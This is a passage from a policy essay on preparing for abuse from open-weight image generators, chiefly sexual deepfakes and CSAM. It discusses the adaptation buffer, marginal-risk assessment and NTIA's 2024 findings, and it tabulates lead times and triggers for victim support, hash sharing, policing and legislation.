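Her alternative is to use the *adaptation buffer*, the limited time between learning that bad actors will soon have an ability and their getting it. Developers can delay the end of the buffer by keeping new models closed for a while, as many already do. Forecasters can make it start sooner by recognising a dangerous ability earlier. If a developer's tests reveal an ability three months before the announcement, and an open copy follows four months after it, defenders could have seven months instead of four, but only if the developer tells them what the tests found.

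Toner writes about cyberattacks and biological weapons. For sexual deepfakes, the first buffer ended in August 2022, so the idea now applies only to abilities that open-weight models still lack.

### How preparation can fail

People may ignore the warning, so a forecast is of little use unless somebody has agreed beforehand how to respond to it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They blame such delays on poor shared understanding, weak institutions and lack of international coordination. Congress did not act in time after OpenAI warned in 2022 that DALL-E 2 might encourage others to invest.

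Some harms also have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues fear this for biotechnology, where a weaker model might design a toxic agent that a stronger one can't counter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI-generated CSAM does harm even when everyone knows it is artificial. Labels are weak even where deception is the problem. In one experiment they cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Reducing the harm from fake nudes therefore depends heavily on avoidance and remedy.

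Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, particularly if several threats arrive at once. A new technique could also make models that are already public more dangerous, leaving no buffer. Something like this happened when new tools made it easy to adapt Stable Diffusion to a private person's face. Even a long buffer may not be enough if defenders build the wrong things. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most measures for building resilience to AI are effective.

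### The case against restricting open-weight models

If preparation can fail in so many ways, a government might prefer to stop developers from publishing weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that it should first establish the *marginal risk*: how much risk open-weight models add to that from closed models and older technology. Their test has six steps:

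1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Establish how large the risk would be without open-weight models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies a test for assessing the risk added by open-weight models to seven studies of different kinds of misuse, and finds six of them incomplete. Those six studies aren't necessarily wrong, but they don't show by themselves that open-weight models increase the risk.

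Non-consensual intimate imagery is one of the cases where Kapoor and colleagues find considerable marginal risk. People had long made fake nudes with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open-weight models let people fine-tune a model on one person and share the result, so that others could use it without any skill. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that generated child sexual abuse material may overwhelm the police.

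Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to stop the spread of general image generators, many of which already run on a phone or laptop. They prefer to act against models tailored to non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and against the distribution of the images. For example, a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known images across platforms. This approach is sensible for models that are already public, but less convincing for the next model, whose developer can still filter the training data or delay release.

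Restrictions also have drawbacks. Open weights let outsiders inspect a model, adapt it and use it without sending private data to a company. Researchers also need them to study safeguards. For example, Abdalla and colleagues could test their protection against fine-tuning because Stable Diffusion's weights were public.

A judgement of marginal risk can quickly go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from open-weight models that find software flaws as low. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls for explicit triggers for new evaluations, and notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

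The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered restricting open-weight models in July 2024, after receiving 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), finds that these models increase the marginal risk of both NCII and CSAM because they can produce enough material to overwhelm moderators and police. But NTIA recommended no restrictions for the time being, because it thought the evidence was too weak either to justify them or to rule them out permanently.

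NTIA's remit largely explains this apparent inconsistency. It covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, and no open-weight image generator then had even 10 billion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's main examples of harm, has 860 million. The clearest damage thus came from models outside that remit. Size is a poor boundary anyway, as NTIA partly concedes in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. Qwen-Image-2.1, for example, is much smaller than the first Qwen-Image but better.

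NTIA also warned that the risks will persist if other countries allow what the United States forbids. That objection is stronger now that Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight image generators. Keeping a model closed doesn't guarantee safety either. NTIA points out that the fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model.

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% reported that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The true share may be higher, because some victims never learn of the images.

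They also identify a weakness in the marginal-risk test, which is that small increases can add up. Suppose ten releases each raise abuse by 5% over the previous level. Each increase looks tolerable, but together they raise abuse by about 63%, because 1.05^10 is about 1.63. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing every model with a baseline from a fixed year.

### A plan for a gap of four to seven months

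Suppose a company is about to announce a closed image generator with an ability that no open-weight model has, and forecasters expect an unrestricted copy four to seven months later. That is near the short end of past gaps. Stable Diffusion took 138 days, while open-weight models took 6 to 15 months to match GPT-4o's generator. Suppose also that the country has done nothing yet about sexual deepfakes.

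For each measure, planners can calculate the latest month in which work has to start:

latest start = gap − lead time

Month 0 is the announcement, and a negative number means the work has to start before it. The lead times in the table are assumptions, which a real government would replace with its own.

| Measure | Lead time in months | Latest start, 4-month gap | 7-month gap | 1-month gap | 24-month gap |
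|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim support | 2 | 2 | 5 | −1 | 22 |
| Hash sharing | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 21 |
| Platform rules | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 20 |
| Police training | 6 | −2 | 1 | −5 | 18 |
| New offences | 18 | −14 | −11 | −17 | 6 |
| Court capacity | 30 | −26 | −23 | −29 | −6 |

Victim support here means a helpline and trained staff in schools, and hash sharing means that platforms exchange fingerprints of known abusive pictures.

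With a gap of four to seven months, a government that waits for the announcement can still set up victim support and hash sharing in time. Platform rules would be ready only if work started the same day, so platforms should have a draft beforehand. To be safe, police training has to start two months before the announcement. If the training covers the new offences, it can't start until the text of the law is ready. The two lead times then add up to 24 months, so work on the law has to begin 20 months before the announcement.

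Nobody outside the company will probably know the date of an announcement 20 months ahead, so a country needs new offences and court capacity permanently, whatever the forecast for a particular model. Legislators can define an offence by what is done to the victim, without naming a technology, so that it also covers later models. Britain, for example, only had to bring an existing offence into force after the Grok pictures appeared.

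The assumed lead times may be too optimistic. If platform rules take eight months instead of four, work on them has to start four months before the announcement. Starting early wastes little, because existing models already cause the harm these measures address.

### If the gap is one month or two years

With a one-month gap, all six measures have to start before the announcement. Afterwards there is time only to alert schools, add staff to existing helplines and tell moderators what to look for. Lengthening the warning would then be the most valuable step. Three months' confidential notice from the developer would extend the buffer from one month to four. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives access to gradually larger groups. This gives defenders more time if whoever makes the copy needs access to the original, but it may do little against a rival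 with its own model.

With a two-year gap, only work on court capacity has to start before the announcement. A government could try out different kinds of victim support and drop those that fail, which would help with the lack of evidence that Bengio and colleagues describe. It should not buy all its tools at once. Detection software bought in the first month might miss the pictures that matter two years later, just as a detector trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 missed pictures from SDXL. The larger danger is that officials assume two years is plenty of time and do nothing for 18 months, by which point the new offences would be a year late.

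### Who could issue the forecast, and what should trigger action

NTIA wants the government to track how long open-weight models take to gain a closed model's new abilities, a period it calls the "policymaking runway". It also admitted in 2024 that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks. Epoch AI already tracks this lag for general models, so a government could pay a similar group to track it for image generators and record when copies without safeguards appear. Bernardi and colleagues also want governments to fund academics and auditors to predict risks.

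Developers know most about their own plans, and the research centre CSET suggested to NTIA that the best way to estimate the lag may be to ask them. But they have an interest in the answer, because a company that sells a closed model may gain from alarm about open ones, while a company that publishes weights may gain from playing down those concerns. A public body such as a national AI safety institute could collect developers' plans in confidence and publish only the resulting range of estimates.

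For each risk, NTIA recommends choosing an indicator, a threshold and possible responses in advance. For image generators, such a scheme might look like this:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Tests reveal a new, abusable ability in an unreleased closed model | The developer informs the public body, which publishes a range |
| The developer announces the model | Schools, helplines and platforms start any short measures still missing |
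| A company that usually publishes weights offers the same ability in a closed service | Helplines add staff and police finish their training |
| An open-weight model shows the ability on a home computer | Everyone treats the gap as over, even if the model has safeguards |

The thresholds should be based on a specific ability, such as editing a photograph while keeping the face recognisable, rather than a model's place in a general ranking. Bengio and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence leave people exposed. Staged triggers ease this problem for helplines and platform rules, but not for courts, where work has to start long before the first event in the table.

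### Why a range is safer than a date

Commenters told NTIA that open models trailed closed ones by six months to a year and a half. Meta thought a general estimate was impossible. EleutherAI, which develops open models, said the lag was hard to predict because funding for such models can disappear "at the whim of a handful of well-resourced individuals". Later measurements also differ. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, and later four. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. These figures mostly describe language models, and estimates for image generators are no more consistent.

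A single date hides this uncertainty, and mistakes in the two directions are not equally costly. If a helpline opens a month early, the government pays a month's wages for little work. If it opens a month late, victims have nobody to call. Let a be the cost of each month early and b the cost of each month late. The cheapest time to be ready, t, is when

P(gap < t) = a / (a + b)

If being a month late is nine times as bad as being a month early, the right-hand side is 1/10, so planners should accept a 10% chance that the copy arrives first. If the copy is equally likely to arrive at any time between four and seven months, they should be ready by 4.3 months. If a forecaster published only the midpoint, 5.5 months, planners who relied on it would be late half the time.
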